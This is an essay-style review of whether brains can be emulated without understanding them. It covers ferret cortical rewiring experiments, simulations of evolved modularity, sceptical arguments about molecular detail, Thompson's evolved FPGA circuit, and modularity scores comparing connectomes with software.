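If a patch of cortex gets its function from its inputs, auditory cortex that receives signals from the eyes should come to work like visual cortex. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT tested this on ferrets. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) reports one of these experiments. One day after the ferrets were born, the researchers destroyed the superior colliculus, a normal destination for nerve fibres from the eye. They also cut off the usual input to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound signals to the cortex. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus. The researchers had left its connections to the cortex intact, so visual signals reached the auditory cortex by the route that sound normally takes.

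Auditory cortex normally contains a one-dimensional map of sound frequency. In rewired ferrets, Roe, Pallas and colleagues found a two-dimensional map of the visual field there instead (*A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*). Sharma and colleagues looked for a more specific feature of normal visual cortex, the grouping of neurons by the angle of the edges they respond to best. In places these groups meet around a point, like the vanes of a toy pinwheel.

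The experimenters showed striped patterns to adult ferrets and recorded activity across the auditory cortex of four rewired animals and the visual cortex of three normal ones. The rewired auditory cortex had pinwheels too, and its neurons were as selective about the stripes' angle as those in normal visual cortex. Connections within the rewired cortex had also changed. A tracer injected at one spot marked about 12 patches of connected cells in both rewired auditory cortex and normal visual cortex, but only about four in normal auditory cortex.

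Rewired cortex only partly resembled visual cortex. It had a quarter as many pinwheels per square millimetre, and its groups of neurons were larger and less regularly spaced. Its neurons also tended to respond to larger regions of the visual field. Some of the difference may come from the input, because most of the fibres that reached the auditory cortex came from a different class of retinal cell than those that supply visual cortex. Sharma and colleagues concluded that input shapes cortical circuits significantly, but within limits.

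A later experiment tested whether the animals could use this cortex to see. The experimenters trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds, then destroyed the normal visual relay so that the animals had to depend mostly on the rewired route. The ferrets still responded to lights as lights. After the experimenters also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals lost most of their ability to detect the lights but could still detect sounds. Their eyesight through the rewired route had been less sharp than normal, but the results were strong evidence that auditory cortex can support some vision.

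### How much the cortical areas differ

The most thorough recent criticism is *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), by the neuroscientists Makin and Krakauer. They argue that even in newborns, the cortex cannot take on just any function in response to experience. Mature areas differ in their molecules, cell arrangement and connections, and Makin and Krakauer think genes largely determine this layout while experience only adjusts it.

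They point out that the ferrets in the behavioural test only had to notice a light. Nobody showed that the animals used their new orientation map to judge angles. The auditory cortex may simply have detected a signal, as it normally does with sound.

Makin and Krakauer also describe an experiment on mice, whose cortex has a separate block of tissue, called a barrel, for each whisker. After experimenters destroyed one barrel with a small stroke, no more neurons responded to its whisker than before, although the usual theory implied that neurons in the neighbouring barrels would switch to it. Some neurons in those barrels had always responded to that whisker, and their responses grew stronger only after the experimenters plucked the other whiskers, forcing the mouse to rely on the remaining one.

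This weakens the idea that cortical areas are interchangeable, but Smigrodzki's argument only requires that they share an underlying way of working, and the critics partly agree with him about that. The experimenters who tested the ferrets' behaviour had suggested that the primary sensory areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality". Makin and Krakauer quote this with approval and think the higher areas have a general capacity to work on several kinds of input from the start.

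Studies of development support the same conclusion. According to *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry*, the cortex begins as a layered sheet with common features throughout. Gradients of molecules that control genes then mark out regions, and neural activity partly directs the formation of local details such as whisker barrels. Adult areas can therefore differ even though they start from a common design. But anyone building a cortex would have to know the later adjustments as well as the design, and those adjustments are the sort of implementation detail that Hanson had in mind.

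The evidence is also narrow. The ferret experiments concern primary sensory areas, whereas ems' work would depend heavily on areas involved in language and planning. The cortex probably builds its areas from a common plan, but nobody has written down the algorithm they supposedly share or shown that a single algorithm would be enough.

Makin and Krakauer's view supports Smigrodzki's position in one respect better than the view that the cortex is fully flexible. If any area could take over any job, an engineer might have to search each em separately for the area that did a particular job. Stable areas with characteristic connections would be easier to find and perhaps to remove.

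### Why evolution might produce modules

The best-known general argument for modularity of parts comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he imagined two watchmakers whose watches each have a thousand parts. One assembles the whole watch in one go, and it falls to pieces if he has to put it down. The other makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and then joins ten larger units into a watch. If there is a one-in-a-hundred chance of an interruption each time they add a part, the first man will take thousands of times as long to finish a watch. Simon thought that complex systems, too, would evolve much faster if they could go through stable intermediate forms.

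Simon called the resulting systems "nearly decomposable", meaning that the interactions within each part are much stronger than those between parts. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently, and in the long run the other parts affect it only through their overall behaviour. In a building with thick walls between the rooms, for example, the temperature evens out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms. Somebody predicting how warm a room will be tomorrow needs to know the average temperature next door but not where the draughts are.

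This idea combines modularity of parts with a kind of separation of levels, since the details inside one "room" don't matter to the others. But we couldn't infer from distinct rooms in the brain whether molecules matter inside them, just as we can't infer this from the separateness of the liver and the lungs.

Simon explained how modules could help a complex system evolve, but natural selection might still connect the modules afterwards. This is what usually happens in computer simulations of evolution. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* explains that non-modular designs are far more numerous than modular ones and usually perform better. Even a population that starts out modular soon stops being so, because there are so many possible connections between modules that one of them almost always improves performance. Hanson would expect the same of evolved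 code. Anyone who believes that evolution makes brains modular therefore has to identify a pressure that favors modularity.

A changing environment may be one cause of modularity. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved networks towards goals that kept changing but always combined the same smaller problems. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* recounts that the networks developed a module for each smaller problem, and that evolution quickly rewired the connections between modules when the goal changed. With a constant goal, the networks usually stayed non-modular. Some evidence from nature supports this explanation, as bacteria whose environments change more often tend to have more modular metabolic networks.

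But the effect is fragile. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that it appears only when the environment changes at certain rates and can fail with other types of network. It is also unclear how many natural environments keep recombining the same problems. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes a simulation of hosts and parasites in which gene networks faced alternating targets but did not become more modular under any settings the researchers tried.

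Modules can also evolve without a changing goal. In the simulations behind *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, one set of genes had to produce new patterns of activity while keeping the old ones, as happens when different organs develop from the same genome. Modules evolved because they kept the patterns from interfering with one another. This may be a better explanation of how bodies develop than of how brains are wired.

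The most relevant simulation for brains is in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013), which tested whether modules arise simply because connections use up resources, as they do in a brain. Each network received an eight-pixel picture and had to report whether both the left and right sides contained a target pattern. In one version, selection rewarded only correct answers. In the other, it also favoured networks with a shorter total connection length, but only a quarter of the time.

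After 25,000 generations, the networks penalised for connections were much more modular than those that weren't. Clune and colleagues measured modularity with a score called *Q*, which compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected in a random network with the same number of connections. The median was 0.42 with the penalty and 0.18 without it. In 56 per cent of the runs with the penalty, the inputs from the left and right sides ended up in separate modules, which never happened in the other runs.

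The networks that evolved with a penalty on connections also performed better. The median one answered every case correctly, while the median network evolved without the penalty was right about 98 per cent of the time. When the experimenters took perfect networks and changed the task to finding a pattern on *either* side, those evolved with the penalty typically adapted in 3 generations and the others in 65. The penalty increased modularity even on a problem that didn't divide into parts, though by less.

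In Clune and colleagues' simulation, pressure to economize made networks both smaller and more modular. This result challenges Hanson's argument, which starts from much the same premise but reaches the opposite conclusion.

The simulation isn't a fair test of Hanson's theory, though. The two halves of the picture appear together, so a network can't easily save neurons by using one detector for both. A brain that judges distance at different times, first to reach for fruit and later to jump a stream, has more to gain from sharing. A better test would give larger networks several tasks with common elements and penalize neurons as well as connections. So far, the simulations show that evolution can produce modules under realistic pressures, but not that those pressures outweighed the benefits of sharing in the human brain.

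### AI first, then editable ems

If intelligence rests on a few principles, somebody may discover them without scanning a brain. Smigrodzki thought AI researchers would discover them first because they can learn much faster than neuroscientists. He knew from his own laboratory work that altering a mouse's genes, observing the effects and starting again takes between six months and two years. Someone who changes a program on a workstation may see the first results in five minutes. He estimated the advantage in time and cost at about four orders of magnitude, and he noted that hardly any advances in AI had come directly from neuroscience.

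The order he predicted looks right so far. AI has advanced a long way since 2016, mostly through general learning methods applied to large amounts of data, while nobody has emulated a mouse brain. That success makes it more plausible that simple principles can produce a lot of intelligence. It is weaker evidence about the brain, since evolution may have produced intelligence through a messier process.

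Smigrodzki's point that ems would be "minor variations on a theme" suggests a way to simplify them. Human brains have the same main regions in much the same places. With enough scans, an engineer could compare brains and use their shared features as a first guess at the generic mind.

How well this comparison would work depends on the scale. Makin and Krakauer stress how similar brain organisation is across people, and say that the cortex's map of the body is largely settled by birth. But Mountcastle reported that the details of such maps differ even between animals of the same species, age and sex. Two people's brains don't correspond neuron by neuron, so an engineer couldn't line up their memories that way. Comparison would also keep any clutter that everyone shares.

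One of Smigrodzki's reasons for optimism is that emulation would speed up neuroscience. He was pessimistic about the field "at least until we can upload neuronal circuits into computers" and experiment on them there. Researchers could then change a circuit, run it and restore the original within minutes, much as programmers do. They wouldn't need to know the brain's principles before making the first em, because ems would help them find those principles. Such experiments would make even a badly tangled brain easier to understand. But an em would have to work before researchers could use it this way, so they would have to make the first one without the knowledge these experiments would provide.

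## The sceptical view: unknown detail is needed, so copying requires understanding

Smigrodzki hoped ems would help researchers find the brain's principles, while Hanson hoped engineers could make an em without knowing them. Both assumed that a scan and a set of cell models would be enough to get a first em running. The sceptics expect such a model to fail because they think the brain relies on details that nobody has catalogued or that modellers plan to leave out.

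Moderate sceptics think emulation is possible, but only after researchers have reverse engineered the brain, which would threaten Hanson's route to ems. Strong sceptics reject the separation of levels because they think there is no level below which a modeller can safely ignore the detail. If they are right, every route to emulation is under threat.

### One scan, two routes

Byrnes takes the moderate view in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). He agrees with Hanson that researchers should start by mapping a human connectome and collecting as much other data as they can. Byrnes expects this to be the slowest and most expensive part of the project.

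After that, researchers on Hanson's route go straight on to build and run cell models, while those on Byrnes's first work out how the brain does what it does. If they then realise that the scan missed something essential, they go back and measure it before they build the em.

Byrnes would prefer Hanson to be right, so his pessimism is not wishful thinking. He worries about advanced AI that doesn't share human aims, and he thinks a copy of a clever, kind person would be a fairly safe alternative if nobody could understand or modify it. If people understood how an em worked, they would be tempted to try reckless experiments, such as training a new one with ten times as many neurons in its cortex.

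### Four mechanisms that a modeller could miss

While a mother suckles her young, cells in part of the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, fire together in a burst every few minutes. Each burst sends a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into her blood, which makes her release milk. Neurons usually coordinate through synapses or direct electrical junctions, but neither links the oxytocin cells. The neuroscientist Gareth Leng, whose group studied them, recalls that explaining how they synchronise their bursts took some twenty years.

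Leng's 2008 computer model reproduced the pulses. In it, the cells release oxytocin and chemicals called endocannabinoids from their dendrites, the fibres that normally receive signals. These spread through the surrounding tissue and affect nearby cells without crossing a synapse. A wiring diagram doesn't show this, so in a model based only on wiring and ordinary spikes, the oxytocin cells would presumably fire out of sync.

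Byrnes also gives the example of an animal that eats something, feels sick a few hours later and learns to avoid that food. It won't learn this if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. In 2015 Adaikkan and Rosenblum found a likely mechanism in insular cortex neurons. A new taste starts two molecular processes there after 15 to 30 minutes. One subsides after about three hours and the other after about eight, and in the meantime they can presumably interact with nausea signals. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds would find the data baffling, because the same input could have different effects depending on what the animal ate that morning.

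Byrnes concedes that ems could manage without food aversions. But he suspects that something similar makes an idea used three hours ago easier to recall than one last thought of yesterday, and that an em would need this to do research. This is a guess. He vaguely remembered a paper that proposed a mechanism but couldn't find it.

His third example is the synaptic triad, found in the thalamus. In a triad, three neurons meet instead of the usual two, and one of them sends signals from a dendrite. A modeller who knows about triads can include them, but Byrnes suspects that the brain contains many more such oddities. If its small components are as varied as the circuits they form, modelling every component may take about as much work as understanding every circuit.

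The last example is the metabotropic receptor, a protein that starts a chain of reactions inside the cell when a signalling chemical binds to it. These reactions can have almost any effect over almost any period. They may change how readily a synapse strengthens, which genes are active, or how much of another signalling chemical the cell makes. Ionotropic receptors, by contrast, immediately change the flow of charged atoms into the cell, which is easy to model. Byrnes, who says he is no expert on metabotropic receptors, thinks modellers would have to trace the reactions experimentally in every kind of neuron that has these receptors.

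These mechanisms make good cell models harder to build, but they don't show that it's impossible. The oxytocin research produced a working model built up from the properties of cells. Hanson wants such a model for every cell type, and he allows up to a thousand years for the whole task. The models may also need only a few extra variables. A modeller might capture the taste mechanism with two slowly changing numbers per cell, though it is difficult to find out that those numbers are needed.

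### Working out why a model fails

Leng's group knew what it was trying to explain, so if the cells in a model didn't pulse, the researchers could see that the model was wrong and try something else. Modellers following Hanson's route would often be copying circuits whose function nobody knows. Byrnes argues that until such a model matches the brain, "you just have a bad model and no clue how to fix it". Even with a fairly close match, someone who doesn't know what a part is for can't tell whether the remaining errors are important.

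Byrnes gives the example of gene activity. He accepts the conventional view that people learn mainly through changes at synapses, but he doubts that modellers can ignore lasting changes inside the cell nucleus. Cells other than neurons matter too. For example, in the brain's internal clock, supporting cells called astrocytes show daily rhythms of gene activity and influence when an animal moves about. Measuring all this in slices of a human brain may be impossible. Researchers who understood what gene activity does in a particular circuit could judge what an em would lose without it, and perhaps find a substitute. If they didn't understand it and their model failed, they wouldn't know whether the missing gene activity was the cause.

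Understanding also allows shortcuts. If an oxytocin cell's only function is to help produce a pulse every few minutes during suckling, an engineer can write a rule that produces the pulse and leave out the chemistry.

The obvious reply is that researchers can check a copy against the original without knowing what either is for, just as someone who can't read Greek can compare a copied page with the original letter by letter. They could stimulate a piece of living tissue, record its response and see whether their model responds the same way. This would expose many missing mechanisms. It would work less well for effects that take hours or depend on chemicals from elsewhere in the body, because the experimenters would have to include the right conditions without knowing what they were. They also couldn't tell which differences between the model and the tissue were harmless and which were serious.

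Byrnes's argument therefore seems to show that finding the faults in an em would be slow and would require some understanding of what its circuits do, but it doesn't show that researchers must understand the whole brain first. They could learn what the oxytocin cells are for without knowing how people do mathematics.

Byrnes's own route requires the brain to divide into components whose functions researchers can work out. Hanson expects that to take a very long time because he thinks the brain is a tangle. If he is right about that and Byrnes is right about the cells, neither route is easy.

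### Training a copy on behaviour

One reader of Byrnes's essay agreed that modelling all the low-level detail would be far too complex and expensive, and proposed skipping it. The reader had belonged to a "Lo-Fi Uploading" group at an emulation workshop. The group's approach relied on distillation, which means training an artificial neural network to reproduce another system's outputs from its inputs. The reader argued that networks trained on captioned pictures have already partly distilled the vision of the people who wrote the captions.

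The group's plan for a mouse would begin with cameras and sensors throughout a laboratory and on the animals. Engineers would build a simulation of the laboratory with a mouse in it, and train a network to control the simulated body as the real mouse controls its own. They would then train a second network to predict the first network's settings from a brain scan. Combining the two would let them use any data they had on an individual's behaviour or brain. The reader thought this did not strictly require neuroscience, although neuroscience would help in choosing the network's design.

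The proposal avoids Byrnes's problem because training corrects the model's errors without anyone having to explain them. The proposal has become more plausible since 2023, as AI systems trained largely on human writing have taken on an increasing amount of skilled work. But the result would not be an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, because the training does not require the network to reproduce the brain's internal chain of causes. The network might match the mouse's behaviour in every recorded situation but behave quite differently in a new one.

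Copying a particular person this way would be harder still. People never mention most of what they remember, so even a lifetime of recordings would leave much of it out. The second network is supposed to fill such gaps from the scan, but its designers would first need long recordings and a detailed brain scan from each of many people. An employer might be happy with a good imitation of a skilled worker, but that imitation would be closer to ordinary AI than to an em.

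### Jones and the molecule

Jones thinks emulation needs much finer detail than Byrnes does. In Soft Machines he accepts that the brain is a kind of computer and sees no need for new physics to explain it. He asks readers to imagine a physicist who says nobody can simulate a mobile phone's processor, because the atoms in every processor are arranged differently. Engineers do simulate processors, and they can because the components have clear thresholds, so many different arrangements of atoms produce the same logical result.

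Like Lee, Jones says this works only because people designed the processor that way, and he sees no reason to expect a clean digital layer in a brain that nobody designed. He adds that signals in the brain constantly remodel the structures that carry them, for example by strengthening a synapse.

Jones considers the molecule the basic unit of biological information processing. Proteins change shape in response to their surroundings. Some open a channel when the voltage across a cell's membrane changes, some trigger the release of neurotransmitter, and others help to strengthen a synapse. He cites a 1995 paper in which Dennis Bray pointed out that a protein can act as a logic gate if its activity depends on which chemicals are bound to it. Networks of such proteins let an amoeba respond sensibly to its surroundings without neurons. Neurons inherited this machinery and added fast electrical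 signals over long distances.

Jones concludes that a true simulation would have to work at the scale of molecules, which is beyond any foreseeable computer. A simpler model would need equations for each synapse, but their parameters differ between synapses and change over time. Somebody who didn't understand the underlying molecules would have to measure each synapse's parameters separately.

Hanson called this "generic skepticism" in his reply on Overcoming Bias. He said that evolution does design things and its designs follow familiar engineering principles. Some digital devices can remodel themselves too, such as FPGAs, chips whose users can rearrange their internal connections. Bones, lungs and blood also consist of molecules, yet engineers have built working replacements for many organs without modelling them molecule by molecule. Most people who think brain emulation is possible already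 expect it to need scans with a lot of chemical detail.

Hanson is right that Jones can't infer the need for a molecular simulation from the fact that proteins change shape. Muscles also contract because of proteins, and a physiologist can predict how hard a muscle will pull without tracking each one. But in comparing the brain with other organs, Hanson overlooks the information it stores. A surgeon can give a patient a stranger's kidney because a kidney stores nothing personal. To copy a particular person, engineers have to recover what that person's synapses have stored, so Hanson's reply doesn't refute Jones's point about individual parameters.

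How serious this objection is depends on how many numbers are needed to describe a synapse. Cells replace most of the proteins in their synapses within weeks, while memories can last for decades. A memory therefore probably does not depend on the exact state of individual molecules, unless something in the cell keeps restoring that state. Memories more likely depend on quantities that cells maintain, such as the number of receptors of a certain type, and a detailed enough scan might record those.

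Jones also argues that molecular processes are inherently random. Hanson answers that randomness is easy to emulate, and Jones himself says a simulation would include it by using a random number generator. Jones traces the randomness to quantum fluctuations and suggests, "only very tentatively", that this might make uploading impossible in principle. But a copy with different random numbers would still behave as the original person might have behaved, which is all that Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard requires.

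### Chemicals outside the wiring diagram

In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum asks whether a connectome would be enough to reproduce a mind. He points out that a connectome omits neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons behave. A neuromodulator can make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts, or silence a whole circuit. In *C. elegans*, neuromodulators affect every neuron and every synapse. Hormones from elsewhere in the body, such as testosterone, also influence behaviour. And a drug can put people to sleep or make them hallucinate, probably without changing any of the connections between their neurons.

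Mandelbaum thinks this leaves two options. One is the biological theory of consciousness, which holds that experience depends on the specific machinery of living brains, so a computer copy would have none. He calls the other subneural functionalism. Functionalists believe that something is a belief or a pain because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. Subneural functionalists add that the things playing these roles are smaller than neurons, perhaps much smaller.

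Subneural functionalism would allow emulation in principle but would remove much of its appeal, which is that engineers needn't fully understand the brain. The finer the necessary detail, the more data engineers would have to record and the more they would have to know about how the brain works. Mandelbaum thinks the project would be infeasible for a long time if it required detail about every molecule.

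This is a convincing argument against copying the wiring alone, but few serious supporters propose that, and most participants in the Oxford workshop already expected to need more. An emulation could also include some detail smaller than a neuron without including every molecule. Recording the dopamine concentration in each small region of the brain, for example, would add very little data by comparison. The main difficulty may be modelling the cells, because if Byrnes is right about receptors, the same concentration could affect different kinds of cell differently.

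Mandelbaum also suggests that ems without conscious feelings might have no desires, and would then do nothing unless someone found another way to motivate them. This threatens Hanson's scenario only if desires can't affect behaviour without feelings. A model that reproduced all the signals leading to a person's movements would get up and go to work, whether or not it felt anything. Leaving out dopamine is a more practical worry, because the signals might then be wrong and the em might do nothing all day.

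### Is the computation separable from the tissue?

Several recent writers have gone further and argued that what a brain computes is inseparable from the material that computes it. Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru call their version "biological computationalism". Their short account, *Biological computation* (Research in Estonia, 2026), places it between two established positions. The first is that the right organisation produces a mind in any material, and the second is that minds depend on the distinctive properties of living brains and bodies.

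In *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), Milinkovic and Aru write that in brains "the algorithm is the substrate". They point to two features that brains have and conventional digital computers lack. First, processes at every scale, from ion channels to brain-wide rhythms, are so closely coupled that a change at one scale alters the entire computation. Second, brains compute with continuous quantities, such as ion flows and electric fields.

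*Computation as Organisation* (2026) takes a similar position, arguing that living systems store, process and act on information at once, through the same physical interactions. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) adds Thagard's argument that all real information processing needs energy and therefore depends on the material that does it.

If every detail at every scale mattered, emulation would fail for the reason Sandberg and Bostrom gave, because a modeller could not stop at any level. But scales can be closely coupled without every detail mattering. The pressure in a car tyre comes entirely from air molecules hitting the rubber, yet a mechanic can predict how the tyre will behave from the pressure alone. Similarly, the Hodgkin–Huxley equations predict how a spike travels along an axon from the combined behaviour of its ion channels, without following each channel. To make their case against emulation,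 Milinkovic and Aru would need to show that summaries of this kind fail in the brain, and that slightly more detailed ones would fail too.

Continuous quantities are a smaller problem, since a digital computer can represent them as precisely as its users like, and noise in the brain swamps very small differences anyway. Thagard's point about energy matters for how fast and cheaply an em could run, but it doesn't show that the em would behave wrongly.

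Much of this literature is about consciousness, which is separate from behaviour. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Even if he is right, an em might still do a lawyer's job without experiencing anything.

Even for consciousness, a difference in material doesn't settle the question. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* points out that a simulated process can differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* distinguishes a simulation, which shares only a mathematical structure with its target, from a duplicate, which also has the relevant physical properties and works by the relevant causal processes. On this definition, a total artificial heart can be a duplicate of a heart, although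 it isn't living muscle. Someone who insists on a duplicate brain therefore still needs experiments to find out which of the brain's properties are relevant.

### A circuit that used the quirks of its chip

Thompson's evolved circuit is the best evidence that the strong view could be true of a signal processor. It ran on an FPGA, the kind of chip Hanson mentioned in his reply to Jones. Thompson represented each candidate circuit as a string of 1,800 bits, which set the functions and connections of 100 cells. A computer loaded the 50 candidates in each generation onto the chip in turn and played each one ten half-second tones, five at 1 kHz and five at 10 kHz. It then scored how well the circuit's average output voltage distinguished the two frequencies.

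An engineer would normally time the incoming waves against a clock, but Thompson didn't provide one. Each cell responded within a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times too fast to time the waves directly. Evolution still produced a circuit, after about 4,100 generations, whose output switched cleanly between two steady voltages as the tone changed.

The manufacturer had built the cells to switch between 0 and 1, but the evolving circuits also used the voltages in between. Thompson wrote that some of their outputs on the way to the solution would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". Only 32 cells mattered in the final circuit, including the unconnected ones. Thompson suggested that the unconnected cells might affect their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

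Later attempts to copy the circuit failed in the way sceptics predict for brains. Engineers simulated it from its logic diagram, trying many time delays, but the simulation never worked. A version built from separate chips didn't work either.

Thompson explains the strangeness by contrasting evolution with human designers, who have to understand what they make. Designers break a system into parts, restrict how the parts interact, then treat each group of parts as a unit and repeat the process. Evolution keeps whatever scores well, so it doesn't need these restrictions. This supports Jones against Hanson on one point, since a process that "does design" doesn't have to produce separate levels.

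However, the circuit had come to rely on conditions that stayed constant during the tests. It worked perfectly across the range of about ten degrees in which it had evolved, but made mistakes at 23.5°C and at 43°C. When Thompson loaded the final population onto another part of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Tech Briefs describes a similar case. A simple logic gate evolved for 27°C increasingly malfunctioned as the temperature rose towards 180°C, and the experimenters had to evolve another for the higher temperature.

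Thompson planned to fix this by testing every candidate circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on one chip's peculiarities would then score badly.

Natural selection has tested brains in much this way. Parents pass on genes, and every child grows a new brain with its cells in slightly different places, so a design that worked only in one particular piece of tissue would not be passed on. Brains also have to keep working through fevers and injuries. For both reasons, the inherited design should depend much less on accidental physical details than Thompson's circuit did.

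This reassurance doesn't fully extend to what people learn. Learning takes place in a single brain, just as Thompson's circuit evolved on a single chip, so a person's memories and skills could depend on quirks of that brain's tissue. Any such quirks would have to survive fevers and the replacement of proteins, because memories do.

Selection makes brains robust only against changes they have faced. No human brain has had to work without astrocytes, hormones or dendrites that release chemicals, so selection has never favoured brains that could do without them. Like Thompson when he held the unconnected cells constant, a modeller who leaves them out can learn only by experiment whether the rest will still work.

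## Measured the same way, is the brain's wiring more modular than software?

Whether a modeller can leave out astrocytes or hormones depends on how well the brain separates its levels. Hanson and Smigrodzki disagreed about the modularity of the brain's parts, which is easier to measure. Anyone with a list of a system's components and connections can calculate a score for how neatly it divides into modules. Biologists now have such lists for a few small nervous systems, and programmers can extract them automatically from code. The scores are fairly easy to calculate, but comparing a brain's score with a program's is harder.

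### Two ways to score modularity

People who study networks often use Newman's modularity score, *Q*, the one that rose in Clune and colleagues' simulations when connections had a cost. Newman and Girvan (2004), in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, introduced it as a way to judge how good a division of a network is. One divides the components, or nodes, into groups and works out what share of the links fall inside the groups. One then subtracts the share that would fall inside them by chance if somebody rewired the network at random but left every node with the same number of links. As a formula,

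*Q* = the sum, over all groups, of *l/L* − (*d*/2*L*)²

where *L* is the number of links in the whole network, *l* is the number inside the group, and *d* is the number of link ends at the group's nodes.

Two triangles joined by one link have seven links in total, three of them inside each triangle, and each triangle has seven of the fourteen link ends. Each triangle therefore contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.179, and *Q* is 0.357. If a second link joins the triangles, using a different node in each, each triangle contributes 3/8 − (8/16)², or 0.125, and *Q* falls to 0.25.

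In a real network nobody knows the right groups beforehand, so a computer searches for the division with the highest *Q*. A *Q* near zero means the links are no more clustered than expected by chance. The maximum is 1, and Newman and Girvan reported that networks with strong groups typically score between about 0.3 and 0.7.

Software researchers have their own measure, propagation cost, which is the share of component pairs in which a change to one can reach the other. *A Longitudinal Study of Identifying and Paying Down Architectural Debt* (2018) explains how to calculate it by making a grid with a row and a column for every file, marking each cell where one file depends on another directly or through other files, and dividing the number of marked cells by the total number of cells.

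Suppose a program has four files in a chain, so that the first uses the second, the second uses the third and the third uses the fourth. A change to the fourth file can affect all four, counting itself. A change to the third can affect three, a change to the second can affect two, and a change to the first affects only itself. That makes 10 of the 16 possible pairs of changed and affected files, a propagation cost of 62.5 per cent. If the files instead form two separate chains of two, the count falls to 6 of 16, or 37.5 per cent.

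Propagation cost is very sensitive to loops. If the fourth file in the chain also uses the first, a change to any file can reach all the others, and this one extra dependency raises the propagation cost from 62.5 to 100 per cent. *Q* in its usual form ignores the direction of links and isn't sensitive to loops in this way. If each of the two triangles is a one-way loop, and the two links between them run in opposite directions, every node can reach every other. The propagation cost is then 100 per cent, although *Q* is still 0.25 and the two groups are still easy to see.

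### Brains have groups, and signals can cross them

The fruit fly shows the same disagreement on a large scale. *Fluctuation-dissipation of the Kuramoto model on fruit-fly connectomes* (Ódor, Papp and Deco, 2025) calculates *Q* for the complete wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain, with 124,891 nodes and about 3.8 million links. It uses the Louvain method, a standard search that moves nodes between groups and merges groups as long as the score improves. *Q* was 0.649 for the whole brain and 0.613 for an earlier map of part of a fly's brain. The fly's brain has strong groups by Newman and Girvan's standard.

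Yet signals can get from almost anywhere in the fly's brain to almost anywhere else. In *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that 93.3 per cent of the brain's 127,978 neurons form a single set in which every neuron can reach every other by following connections in the direction that signals travel. A change could spread between any two neurons in this set, and such pairs make up 0.933 × 0.933, or 87 per cent, of all pairs in the brain, so the fly's propagation cost must be at least 87 per cent.

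The big set is connected even though the wiring is sparse and mostly local. The chance that one randomly chosen neuron connects to another is about 1 in 6,200, and over 71 per cent of connections link neurons within 50 micrometres of each other. But the average route between two neurons in the set takes only 4.42 steps, and the longest takes 13. The set also doesn't depend on a few hubs to stay connected. When Lin and colleagues deleted neurons from the network, starting with the best connected, the set held together until they had removed every neuron with more than about 50 connections. It then split into the left and right halves of the brain.

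The fly's groups of neurons also can't be cut out as separate lumps of tissue. In *Modularity, Hierarchical Flows and Symmetry of the Drosophila Connectome*, Grindrod, Lambiotte and Sahasrabuddhe (2024) studied 32,272 neurons in the central part of the brain, looking for groups in which a signal moving at random would tend to linger. They found 67 modules, 21 of which accounted for most of the traffic. Many stretched across the brain and seemed to lie over one another in layers. The modules corresponded only loosely to groups based on position. They were strikingly symmetrical between left and right, even though the method used no information about where the neurons were, which suggests that they are a real feature of the brain and not an accident of the calculation.

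For the roundworm, *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome* reports ten groups, but adds that their boundaries vary with the method and with a threshold the researcher has to choose arbitrarily. There is generally no single correct grouping. An earlier version of the same work, *Functions of C. elegans neurons from synaptic connectivity*, counts 473 nodes in the network because it includes the muscles as well as the 302 neurons. Other researchers leave the muscles out, so their modularity scores are for a different network with the same name.

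Ódor and colleagues quote *Q* values of 0.91 to 0.92 for human connectomes, much higher than the values for flies, but this doesn't show that a person's neurons are more neatly grouped than a fly's. Nobody has mapped a whole human brain neuron by neuron. The nodes in these networks are patches of tissue in a brain scan, each containing a great many neurons, and the links are estimates of the nerve fibres running between patches. Such methods may also miss long connections more often than short ones, which would tend to raise *Q*, because long connections are the most likely to run between groups.

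### What programs score

The best-known measurements of software compare Linux, an operating system developed by volunteers around the world, with Mozilla, a web browser that began as a commercial product of Netscape. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2006) mapped the dependencies between the source files of each. Linux had a propagation cost of about 5 per cent, while the first public version of Mozilla had about 17 per cent. Later in 1998, Mozilla's programmers redesigned it to make it more modular. Its propagation cost then fell below 3 per cent, which made it more modular than Linux.

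Taken at face value, a propagation cost of at least 87 per cent makes the fly's brain far more entangled than any of these programs. The fly has dozens of times as many neurons as the programs had files, but this difference in size doesn't explain the gap. For a given pattern of local dependencies, a larger system should have a lower propagation cost, because more of its pairs lie far apart. For example, doubling the two separate pairs of files to four pairs halves the propagation cost from 37.5 to about 19 per cent.

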